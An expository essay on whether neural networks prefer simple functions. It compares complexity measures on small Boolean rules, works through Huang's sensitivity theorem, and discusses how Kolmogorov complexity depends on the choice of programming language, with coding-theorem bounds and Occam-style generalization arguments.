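# How disagreement among complexity measures affects the claim that neural networks prefer simple functions

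## What it means to call a learned function simple

A neural network is a program with a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Modern networks have many more weights than they need to fit their examples. Classical learning theory suggests that such networks should overfit, which means memorizing the examples and doing badly on new ones, but they mostly don't. A popular explanation is that training tends to find one of the simpler functions that fit the examples, and that in the real world the simpler function is often the right one. Researchers call this preference for simple functions simplicity bias.

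Researchers define "simple" in different ways. A function may count as simple if a short program computes it, if a list of its outputs compresses well, or if its output rarely flips when one bit of the input changes. Other measures are based on the network's weights, such as how large they are or how fast the error rises when they change slightly. Two measures can rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders, so the claim that networks prefer simple functions may be true by one measure and false by another.

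### Weights and functions

The learned function is the input-output rule that a trained network computes. The weights are one way of producing it. The smallest network that shows the difference has one input x, one hidden unit, and two weights, w and a. The unit multiplies x by w and replaces a negative result with zero (this replacement is the ReLU, a standard activation function), and the output layer multiplies what remains by a:

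f(x) = a · max(0, w · x)

The network a·max(0, wx) doubles positive inputs and returns 0 for negative ones whenever w and a are positive and their product is 2, so infinitely many weight settings produce this one function. The sum of the squared weights is 5 for w = 2 and a = 1, and also for w = 1 and a = 2, but it is 16.25 for w = ½ and a = 4. Judged by the size of its weights, the third network is therefore the most complex, although all three give the same output for every input.

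*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the correspondence between weight settings and functions the parameter-function map. The map matters because gradient descent changes the weights, while how well a network answers on new inputs depends on the function those weights produce.

Training examples alone do not determine which function is learned. Suppose the task is to learn a rule that takes three bits and returns one. There are eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the training set gives the answer for five of the inputs, 2³ = 8 rules agree with all of it and differ only on the other three inputs. With seven input bits there are 2¹²⁸ rules, and a training set that covers half the inputs still leaves 2⁶⁴ of them, about 18 billion billion. Valle Pérez and colleagues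 checked that a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, roughly 2,000 weights, can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ rules.

Something other than the data must therefore determine which function is learned. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learning algorithm uses to generalize from its training examples to new inputs. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) attribute these assumptions to the architecture, the optimization method, the training objective and any penalty added to it. A linear model, for example, learns from few examples but generalizes correctly only when the true rule is linear.

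Simplicity bias is one kind of inductive bias, and Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the two terms in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* On a dataset of house-number photographs, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity, so the complexity score did not capture what separated them.

### Two families of measure

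A complexity measure assigns a number to a function or a network, where a lower number means simpler. A function-space measure depends only on the inputs and outputs, so it gives the same score to all three of the tiny networks above. One example is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how well a string of outputs compresses. Another is average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to the input that flip the output, averaged over all inputs. A parameter-space measure depends on the weights. Examples are the sum of squared weights and sharpness, which is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly.

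Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, argue for measuring simplicity in function space because simplicity is ultimately a property of the learned function, and many weight-based scores can change when someone rewrites the same function with other weights. The argument for weight-based measures is that training acts directly on the weights. If gradient descent favours anything directly, it probably favours some kind of weight setting, and a preference among functions follows indirectly.

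Function-space measures also have a practical problem because an image classifier has too many possible inputs to list. Zhang and colleagues instead draw straight lines between pairs of data points, fit a polynomial to the network's output along each line, and average the degrees, giving more weight to terms with larger coefficients. The result depends only on the function and the choice of lines.

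### Four claims under one name

The phrase "simplicity bias" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for the rest.

The random-weights claim is that untrained networks with random weights usually compute simple functions. To test it, researchers draw weights at random, record the resulting function, score its complexity, and repeat this many times (up to ten billion for Valle Pérez and colleagues). Theorems about random networks are also relevant to the claim.

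This claim often appears alongside a weaker one, that any particular simple function is more likely than any particular complex one. The weaker claim does not imply that a typical draw is simple, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Suppose one simple function comes up in 1% of draws, and 99 million complex functions share the other 99% equally. The simple function is then a million times more likely than any given complex one, but 99% of draws are still complex.

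The end-of-training claim is that training ends at simple functions. Testing it requires training networks until they fit their data, then comparing the functions they learn with others that fit the same data. Without that comparison, the claim is hard to interpret. If someone trains a network on pictures with random labels, every function that fits will be complicated on those pictures, so the claim can mean at most that training found one of the less complicated ones.

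Results from randomly drawn weights apply to trained networks only under an extra assumption. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that gradient descent samples more or less uniformly from the region of weight space with zero training error. If that holds, training finds the functions that take up most of that region.

The volume hypothesis is disputed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two experiments that support opposite conclusions. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified its whole training set correctly. The networks they found this way did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent, but the method is feasible only for tiny training sets, and theirs had at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each level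 of performance on new data. In many of their models, most of the low-error volume consisted of networks that did about as well as those trained by gradient descent, or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They compared gradient training with random sampling on small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew. Their explanation seems plausible, though 600 images is still very few.

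*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested the same link by varying the scale of the random starting weights and checking whether the trained network still depended on it. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, networks that all fitted more than 99.5% of their training photographs had average test accuracies ranging from 58.6% to 85.0%, depending on the starting scale. A well-tuned standard recipe eliminated the difference. So whether a random network's bias survives training depends on the training recipe. In these tests, both groups measured accuracy on new data and not complexity, so it remains open whether the functions that survive are simple.

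The order-of-learning claim is that networks learn simple functions first. Evidence for it comes from copies of the network saved at intervals during training. A finished network can't provide this evidence, because a network that learns simple functions first can still end up with almost any function. For example, it can learn the smooth trend in noisy data early and later memorize the noise. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broader criticism that most AI research treats models as finished artifacts when it should study the process that produced them.

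The behaviour of random networks also doesn't show the order in which a network learns the parts of a function. *Neural Redshift* makes this point about spectral bias, the tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Spectral bias occurs during training, where the effects of architecture and gradient descent mix, and Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks to separate the two.

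The generalization claim is that simple functions generalize better. Researchers usually express it in terms of the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. Some researchers train many networks and check whether the ones with lower complexity scores have smaller gaps. Others shift a network's preference toward simpler or more complex functions and measure how its accuracy on new data changes.

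Whether a preference for simple functions helps a network generalize depends partly on the rule it has to learn. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their small network generalized badly when the rule was random, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest, since no learning algorithm does better than another on average across all possible rules. In their 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues looked for tasks where simple functions are not the best choice, using an outer training loop to design the activation function for each dataset. For image classification, the loop produced something very close to what practitioners already use. For regression and some of the tabular datasets they tried, the better networks computed more complex functions than the standard ones did.

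### Three positions on the disagreement

One response to the variety of measures is to treat them all as proxies for a single underlying simplicity. The usual candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes an object in a fixed programming language. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers use approximations. Valle Pérez and colleagues lean toward this view. They note that there is nothing fundamental about Lempel-Ziv complexity, repeat their analysis with several other measures, and call the similar results a sign of robustness. They also say that the measures differ in which regularities they detect and that the best one remains an open question. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) commits to the view more strongly. It treats learning as compression, where the total description length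 is the length of the learner's rule plus the length of the data given that rule, and reports that networks select features along the same path as an optimal compressor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the general view that simplicity is objective and the measures all track it imperfectly. On this view, disagreement between measures is measurement error and should shrink as the proxies improve.

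A second position holds that simplicity exists only relative to an architecture, an input encoding and a measure. On this view, "networks prefer simple functions" is neither true nor false until all three are specified. Its defenders mostly argue for one part at a time. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is not inherent to networks and comes from particular components: ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the signal inside the network). Das and colleagues write that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" and decline to choose among them. On encoding, Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. For example, the rule "return the last bit" gives 01010101 when the three-bit inputs are in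 numerical order, and 00001111 when they are sorted by their last bit.

The architecture part of this position has a mild version and a strong one. In the mild version, which *Neural Redshift* supports, the preference varies with the architecture but the standard of simplicity stays fixed. A simplicity realist can accept this, and may even find support in the paper, since its measures of frequency, polynomial order and compressibility correlated closely with one another. The strong version says that a function is simple if a given architecture computes it easily. But then every architecture prefers simple functions by definition, and the claim that neural networks prefer them no longer explains anything.

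The third position is that no available measure is reliable enough to support the claim. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, come closest to defending it. They examined measures computed from trained networks and argue that many are fragile, because a change of optimizer or learning rate that barely affects the network's performance can reverse the trend in the measure. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a broadly applicable measure of simplicity "remains elusive". But Zhang and Louis exempt from this criticism a function-space measure, based on the probability that random weights fit the training data, and Zhang and colleagues go on to propose the polynomial degree described above. The objection is a serious problem for the generalization claim, which relies heavily on scores from trained networks. It is much less of a problem for the random-weights claim for rules on seven bits,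 because a researcher can write out all 128 outputs and calculate a function-space score exactly.

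## Four small functions ranked by six measures

Four input bits allow only 16 inputs, so a reader can work out function-space scores for a four-bit rule by hand. This section compares four rules on the bits x₁ to x₄. The first-bit rule returns x₁. AND returns 1 only when all four bits are 1. Parity returns 1 when an odd number of bits are 1. The last rule is a random truth table, as if from a coin toss for each input, with outputs 0010110010001101 for inputs 0000 to 1111 in order.

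| | First bit | AND | Parity | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs in numerical order | 0000000011111111 | 0000000000000001 | 0110100110010110 | 0010110010001101 |
| Output entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Terms in the smallest OR-of-ANDs formula | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Linearly separable | yes | yes | no | no |
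| Program length (Python characters) | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

### Working out the scores

Output entropy depends only on p, the share of inputs for which a rule returns 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) use the formula −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. Entropy is 1 bit when half the outputs are 1, and 0 when all the outputs are the same. AND returns 1 on one input in 16, so its entropy is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 bits. The random table returns 1 on seven of the 16, so its entropy is 0.99 bits.

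Entropy depends on how many 1s there are, not where they fall, so the first-bit rule and parity get the same score. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, calls a preference for low entropy trivial, because a network with that preference mostly repeats the more common answer. Her example of how entropy differs from compressibility is the string 0101…, which has maximum entropy but compresses very well. Many low-entropy strings also compress well, so a researcher who measures only compressibility can mistake a preference for low entropy for a preference for compressible strings.

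Average sensitivity here is the mean, over the 16 inputs, of the number of single-bit changes that alter the output. For AND, that number is 4 for the input 1111, 1 for each of the four inputs with exactly one 0, and 0 for the other eleven, so the average is 8/16, or 0.5. Every single-bit change flips parity, so its average is 4. In a random table, each neighbouring input has a different output with probability one half, which gives an expected average sensitivity of 2. The random table used here has exactly that value.

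Fourier degree needs a change of notation. Write each bit, and the output, as +1 for 1 and −1 for 0. Every rule then equals exactly one sum of products of input bits, each with its own coefficient. Heckel, Schober and Bossert (2011) give the two-bit AND as an example in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks*:

AND(x₁, x₂) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

The longest product has two bits, so the degree is 2. The first-bit rule is x₁, which has degree 1. Four-bit parity is −x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has degree 4. Four-bit AND has a constant of −7/8 and a coefficient of 1/8 on each of the 15 possible products, including x₁x₂x₃x₄, so its degree is also 4.

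A four-bit rule has degree 4 exactly when its count of 1s on inputs with an even number of 1-bits differs from its count on inputs with an odd number. Any rule with an odd number of 1s therefore has degree 4, including AND, which has one, and the random table, which has seven. About 80% of all four-bit rules have degree 4.

An OR-of-ANDs formula is a list of terms joined by OR, where each term is an AND of some bits or their negations. The random table needs four terms:

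(x₂ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄) OR (NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃ AND NOT x₄)

Parity needs eight terms, the most any four-bit rule can need. Flipping any bit changes parity's output, so each term must include all four bits and can cover only one of the eight inputs where parity is 1. If AND's outputs are swapped, so that it returns 0 only on 1111, its smallest formula grows from one term to four, while its other five scores stay the same.

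A rule is linearly separable if some choice of weights for the bits makes the weighted sum exceed a threshold exactly when the output is 1. These are the rules that a perceptron, a network with a single unit, can compute. AND is linearly separable, with four weights of 1 and a threshold of 3.5. The random table is not, because it returns 1 for 0010 and 0100 but 0 for 0000 and 0110. For any weights, the sums for the first two inputs add up to the same total as the sums for the last two, so the first two can't both exceed the threshold if neither of the last two does. The same argument rules out parity, which returns 1 for 0001 and 0010 but 0 for 0000 and 0011. Only 1,882 of the 65,536 four-bit rules are linearly separable.

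For program length, let i be the input read as a number from 0 to 15. In Python, `i>7` computes the first bit, `i>14` computes AND, `27030>>i&1` computes parity, and `45364>>i&1` computes the random table. The last two are lookup tables in which the number's binary digits are the outputs and `>>i&1` picks out the i-th one. These expressions are short, though not provably the shortest, and their lengths would differ in another programming language.

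### Where the rankings reverse

AND is the simplest of the four functions by average sensitivity and by entropy, but it ties for the most complex by Fourier degree. Its degree is high because its Fourier expansion includes the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. That product contributes only (1/8)², or 1/64, to the sum of the squared coefficients, which is always 1. Fourier degree doesn't depend on the size of a coefficient, as long as it isn't zero.

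AND also has a lower average sensitivity than the first-bit rule, even though it uses four bits and the first-bit rule uses one. Heckel and colleagues explain that average sensitivity is low either when a rule nearly always returns the same answer or when it depends on few bits. AND scores low for the first reason. A balanced rule, one that returns 1 on exactly half its inputs, can't have an average sensitivity below 1. This follows from the Poincaré inequality, a standard result in O'Donnell's 2021 textbook on Boolean functions. So the first-bit rule has the lowest average sensitivity a balanced rule can have, and AND scores lower only because it returns 0 on nearly all inputs.

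Parity is more complex than the random table by sensitivity (4 against 2) and by formula size (8 against 4), and no four-bit rule scores higher than parity on either measure. A rule reaches maximum sensitivity only if its output changes whenever any one input bit flips, and a random table almost never has this regularity. Parity is also easy to describe in one sentence, which program length should reflect but doesn't on four bits.

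### Parity and program length on larger inputs

A four-bit rule has 16 one-bit outputs, which fit in two characters of ordinary text. Any such rule therefore has a program only slightly longer than the code that looks up an answer in a list, so parity's regularity can't shorten its program by much.

The expression `i.bit_count()%2` also computes parity, by counting the 1s in i and taking the remainder after division by 2. At 15 characters it is longer than the four-bit lookup table, but it works for inputs of any length. The lookup table doubles in size with each extra bit. At six bits it holds 64 outputs and takes about 23 characters in hexadecimal, so the counting expression is shorter. At 20 bits the table holds 1,048,576 outputs and takes about 262,000 characters, while the counting expression still takes 15.

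Clever programs can compress some random tables, but not many, because there are too few short programs. A table on 20 input bits has N = 1,048,576 outputs, so there are 2ᴺ possible tables but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than N − 10 bits. Each program produces at most one table, so fewer than one table in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits over writing out the outputs, whatever the language. The same argument holds for four input bits, but those tables are only 16 bits long, so switching languages can easily change a program's length by more than the difference between a regular rule and a random one.

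The measures still disagree about parity when the inputs are longer. At 20 bits, parity is among the simplest rules by program length but among the most complex by sensitivity and formula size. Its average sensitivity is 20, against an expected 10 for a random table, and its smallest OR-of-ANDs formula has 524,288 terms.

### Which measures must agree

Some measures limit how high others can be. A rule with few 1s must have low average sensitivity, since each 1 is next to only a few other inputs. It must also have a fairly short formula. Mingard and colleagues prove that the number of AND and OR operations needed is less than 2n times the number of 1s (or of 0s, if there are fewer), where n is the number of input bits. For four-bit AND the bound is 8, and the true number is 3. But a rule with a short formula can have many 1s. The first-bit rule has eight and needs no operations.

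Linearly separable functions also have an average sensitivity of at most √n. On four bits this bound is 2, which rules out parity but not the random table. On 20 bits it is about 4.5, which rules out a typical random table too. Linear separability does not limit degree, since AND is linearly separable and has the highest possible degree.

The most important link is between degree and maximum sensitivity, which is the largest sensitivity count at any one input. It is 1 for the first-bit rule and 4 for the other three (in the random table, 0010 returns 1 and all four of its neighbours return 0). Huang (2019) proved, in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, that

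maximum sensitivity ≥ √(Fourier degree)

for every Boolean function. Earlier work had already established that maximum sensitivity is at most the square of the degree. If either of the two is small, then, the other can't be very large. Whether such a link existed had been an open question for almost thirty years.

The proof starts with a rule on n bits that has degree n. By the shortcut above, the rule outputs 1 on unequal numbers of even inputs (those with an even number of 1-bits) and odd inputs. Flipping its output on every odd input therefore gives a new rule that has the same output on a set M containing more than half of all inputs. Neighbouring inputs differ in one bit, so one is even and the other is odd, and the flip changed exactly one of their outputs. If both are in M, they have the same output under the new rule, so they had different outputs under the original. An input in M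 with k neighbours in M therefore has a sensitivity of at least k under the original rule.

Huang still has to prove that some input in M has at least √n neighbours in M. He builds a matrix with a row and a column for every input. The entry for two neighbouring inputs is 1 or −1, and every other entry is 0. He chooses the signs so that the square of the matrix is n times the identity matrix, which forces half of its eigenvalues to be √n and half to be −√n. M contains more than half of the inputs, so by a standard theorem, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n when he keeps only the rows and columns for M. That eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of neighbours that any input has within M. If a rule's degree is below n, the same argument works on the bits in its longest product once the other bits are fixed.

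The square-root bound allows a function's sensitivity to be much smaller than its degree. For example, one function splits 16 bits into four groups of four and returns 1 if every group contains at least one 1. Its degree is 16, but its maximum sensitivity is only 4.

Huang's theorem brought maximum sensitivity into a family of measures that already bounded one another in this loose way. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) lists the family, which includes degree, decision-tree depth and approximate degree. Decision-tree depth is the number of bits one has to read in the worst case, choosing each bit based on the values already read. Approximate degree is the lowest degree of a polynomial that comes within 1/3 of the correct output on every input. *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (Aaronson,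 Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) uses Huang's theorem to prove that degree is at most proportional to the square of approximate degree. All of these measures concern the worst case and assume that a program reads the original bits one at a time. If the program may ask for the parity of any group of bits, it can compute parity with one question, and a similar change in how the inputs are encoded would make parity as simple as the first bit.

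Average sensitivity is not part of the family. On 20 bits, AND has degree 20 and maximum sensitivity 20, but its average sensitivity is about 0.00004. *Degree and Sensitivity* (Gopalan, Servedio and colleagues, 2016) explains that average sensitivity equals average degree, which is the average number of bits per product in the expansion, with each product weighted by its squared coefficient. In four-bit AND, 15 products have a weight of 1/64 each and contain 32 bits in all, so the average degree is 32/64 = 0.5, the same as the average sensitivity.

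The average-case measures agree with one another, and the worst-case measures loosely do too. Between the two groups, the implication runs mainly one way. Average sensitivity can't be larger than the degree, so a low degree guarantees a low average. O'Donnell proves that a low average guarantees most of the weight lies on short products, but the remaining weight can be on products of any length. For 20-bit AND, the rule "always return 0" is right on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs. That input barely affects an average, but a worst-case measure can depend on it entirely. Either kind of measure is reasonable, and the choice depends on whether that one input matters.

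The choice of measure can also decide which of two rules counts as the simpler explanation of the same data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) give a four-bit example in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*. In ±1 notation, the true rule returns x₂x₃ when x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ is −1. Every training example has x₂ = +1, so a second rule that returns x₃ when x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ otherwise also fits the data. The two rules differ only on the quarter of all inputs where x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1. Both have Fourier degree 3, but the second has a lower average degree, 2 compared with 2.5. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a preference for short descriptions might instead favour the true rule, because it multiplies two adjacent bits in both cases.

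## Program length and the choice of programming language

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f in a fixed language. The language must be universal, meaning it can express any computation that any other language can. Python is universal, ignoring memory limits. Theorists usually use an idealized computer, the universal Turing machine, whose programs are strings of bits.

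The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c

for every function f. The constant depends on the two languages but not on f. To see why, start with the shortest program for f in V. A programmer who has only U can write an interpreter for V, which is a program in U that reads V code and carries it out. The interpreter followed by the V program computes f, so K_U(f) is at most K_V(f) plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every f. Swapping the languages gives the other half of the theorem, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

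### A language with parity built in

A rule on 20 bits can be written in Python as an expression in i, the input read as a number. `i>>19` computes the first bit, `i+1>>20` computes AND, and `i.bit_count()%2` computes parity. This example assumes that no shorter expressions exist.

We can define a second language in which the single character `#` computes parity and every other program is `!` followed by a Python expression. This language is also universal, since it can run anything Python can, using one extra character.

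| Shortest program (characters) | First bit | AND | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Python with parity built in | 6 | 8 | 1 |

In the new language, parity moves from the most complex of the three functions to the simplest. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of 14 characters, the number the new language saves on parity. Two functions can therefore swap places only if their Python lengths differ by at most 14 characters. A typical random truth table on 20 bits takes about 262,000 characters, so it is more complex than parity in both languages.

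The constant can be much larger than 14. If `#` stood for one particular random table instead of parity, that table would have length 1 and the constant would be about 262,000. Someone can design a universal language that ranks any finite list of functions in any chosen order.

### From short programs to probable functions

The usual link between program length and networks is a theorem about random programs. Imagine a universal machine that reads its program from a series of coin flips. No program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends, and a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). Let P(x) be the probability that the machine prints x. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs print x as well, but Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that they raise the probability by at most a constant factor:

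2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

This is the coding theorem. Up to the constant factor, each extra bit of complexity halves an output's probability.

A network with random weights resembles this machine, with the weights as the program and the function as the output. But unlike a universal machine, which can run any program, a network of fixed size can compute only the functions its architecture allows. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers limited systems of this kind, which they call maps. A map is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs.

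Let P(x) now be the share of a map's inputs that produce the output x. Anyone who has the map can run it on every input, tabulate P(x), and give each output a code word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so that more frequent outputs get shorter words. An output that a quarter of the inputs produce gets three bits. The code word fully describes x to anyone who has the map, so the shortest description of x given the map can be longer than the code word by at most a constant. P(x) is therefore at most 2^(−L), up to a constant factor, where L is the length of that shortest description.

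Two more steps make the result usable. If the map takes few bits to describe compared with its outputs, having the map barely shortens the description of x, so K(x) can replace the description length given the map. And since no algorithm can calculate K(x), an estimate K̃(x) from a compression method takes its place. The bound is then

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

In the last step, Dingle and colleagues assume this form of the bound rather than prove it. They call it an ansatz and then test it.

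The constants a and b depend on the map and on how complexity is estimated, but not on x. Dingle and colleagues estimate a as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity score among them. Their default for b is 0, though a small sample of outputs can give a better value. For a model of how RNA strands of 55 letters fold, they obtained a = 0.32 and b = 3.2, and the resulting line closely followed the upper edge of the data.

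A network with seven input bits has 2¹²⁸ possible rules to compute. If the complexity scores run up to 128, then a = 1. With b = 0, a rule with a score of 20 has a probability of at most about one in a million, and the limit for the most complex rules is 2⁻¹²⁸, which is also the probability each rule would have if all were equally likely. A map with no preference therefore satisfies the bound, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that any map is biased. It predicts only what the bias will look like if there is one.

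Some maps are strongly biased but have no preference for simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues built one from a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, each set at random to +1 or −1. Each row gives the weights for one output bit, which is 1 when the weighted sum of the input bits is at least zero. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The map violates the condition that a map be easy to describe, because the grid holds 1,024 random choices. When they built the grid by repeatedly shifting a single simple row, the preference for simple outputs appeared.

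This map looks like one layer of a network, but in the random-weights claim the weights are drawn at random and the map is the architecture, which usually has a short description.

### Simple outputs that rarely appear

The coding theorem gives a lower bound on an output's probability because a universal machine can run the shortest program for any output. A less powerful map may be unable to run that program, or may need a long and unusual input to produce the same output. In the extreme case, a single-unit network can't compute parity on 20 bits with any weights, so parity has probability zero even though a 15-character program computes it.

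Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give a less extreme example from RNA. Two shapes that 15-letter strands can fold into have the same complexity score, 21.4, but one is about 560 times as likely as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which are hard to form, so only specially ordered sequences fold into it.

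Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found outputs with both low complexity and low probability in essentially every map they examined. For one dataset, they converted World Bank time series into 16-bit strings by writing 1 for values above the series average and 0 for values below it. A string of 0s followed by 1s was about a thousand times as frequent as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although both had the same low complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first string, while the second requires one very low value in a run of high ones.

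They also tested how often the simpler of two outputs was the more probable one. For a finite-state transducer, a very simple kind of computer, this was true for 79% of pairs generated from random inputs, but for only 63% of pairs picked evenly from all outputs. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

The two figures differ because many outputs have probabilities far below the bound, but these outputs are rarely drawn. The 2019 paper shows that outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a total probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, outputs with probabilities at least 1,000 times smaller than the bound make up at most about 0.2% of random draws. They are rare because only unusually simple inputs produce them, and few inputs are simple.

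So the bound describes a typical random draw fairly well, but it gives little information about a particular simple function chosen in advance. This also matters for generalization because, as Alaskandarani and Dingle point out, if networks and nature each favour only some of the simple functions, the two sets may not overlap much.

### Whether any reasonable language will do

Alaskandarani and Dingle think the choice of language is a smaller problem than simple but improbable outputs. They argue that the constant matters mostly for outputs with low complexity, and that many real phenomena are highly complex, whereas improbable simple outputs remain common even when outputs are large. The 2018 results also give some reason not to worry much about the choice of language. The bound fitted RNA folding, a model of the body clock and a model of financial trading, and Dingle and colleagues report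 that their main results held when they changed the complexity measure.

The opposing argument is that people only ever compare functions on finite problems. Musat (2026) writes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, on finite data, someone could choose the language to fit any notion of simplicity, and credits the point to Daniel Herrmann (2020) and Sven Neth (2023). Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the same point in terms of probabilities. Any probability distribution amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the distribution favours. If every language is acceptable, the claim that networks prefer simple functions is as empty as it is when each architecture is judged by its own standard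 of simplicity.

The choice of language matters more for small problems. An interpreter between two ordinary languages is far longer than the 128 outputs of a seven-bit rule, so the invariance theorem doesn't constrain the ranking of such rules. For larger networks, it constrains some comparisons. If the constant between two languages is 100,000 bits, two functions whose complexities differ by a million bits must rank in the same order in both languages, but two that differ by a few thousand may not.

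A separate line of work tries to justify preferring short programs by counting them. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published the standard theorem in 1987. There are few short programs, so a bad one is unlikely to fit all the training examples by luck. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), objects that a very similar theorem would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

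*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* shows that a generalization guarantee need not depend on programs being short. It numbers all programs and, given n training examples, considers only those whose number is a prime up to n. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 programs. The chance that any of them fits all 1,000 examples but is wrong on 1% or more of new cases is below 1%. As n grows, most of these programs are long, and a random set of the same size would work equally well. The guarantee holds because the candidates are few and are chosen before anyone sees the data. Short programs are one such set, but which programs are short depends on the programming language.

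In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann leaves out parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm that rule out his reversed version. But they defend these algorithms only as a practical tool, not as a proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a qualified form of the razor, in which simplicity is a property of classes of hypotheses, not of individual ones. On that reading, the theory gives no reason to call one function simpler than another.

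Ebtekar and colleagues propose to fix the language by fixing what the observer already knows. The observer's information vantage point, as they call it, consists of a universal computer and a store of background information that programs can read without adding to their length. For a program running on an ordinary computer, the store might be a snapshot of its disks and the web. The complexity of a function is then the length of the shortest program that computes it with access to the store. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but a short command is enough if the store contains a copy. The choice of computer hardly matters, because if the observer knows of a better language, its interpreter is already in the store.

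Their main theorem compares two predictors of a sequence of data. The first averages over all programs, giving more weight to those that are short from the vantage point. The second can be any other predictor. Both are scored by log loss, which is high when a predictor gave low probability to what happened. The second predictor can beat the first by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the store lacks, plus a constant. For instance, a predictor with the test answers written into it would win easily, but nobody could write it without knowing the answers.

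This is a good answer to the question of which language an observer should use, but it gives up on absolute simplicity, since two observers with different stores can rank the same functions differently. Ebtekar and colleagues say that they are replacing simplicity with accessibility. It's less clear what an untrained network's store would contain. They suggest that common computing operations might inform it, but choosing those operations seems to raise the original problem again, because whether parity is on the list affects how simple parity is.

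### Applying the theorems to real networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map from weights to functions meets the conditions for the 2018 bound. A program for the map only needs to read the list of weights, fill in the network and run it on every input. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of input bits n, while a typical rule takes 2ⁿ bits to write out. This argument is convincing for large n. With seven input bits, though, a typical rule fits in 128 bits, or 16 characters of text, which is shorter than code that builds and runs a network. The derivation therefore doesn't cover their small network, and evidence for that network has to come from drawing random weights and scoring the resulting functions, usually by Lempel-Ziv complexity.

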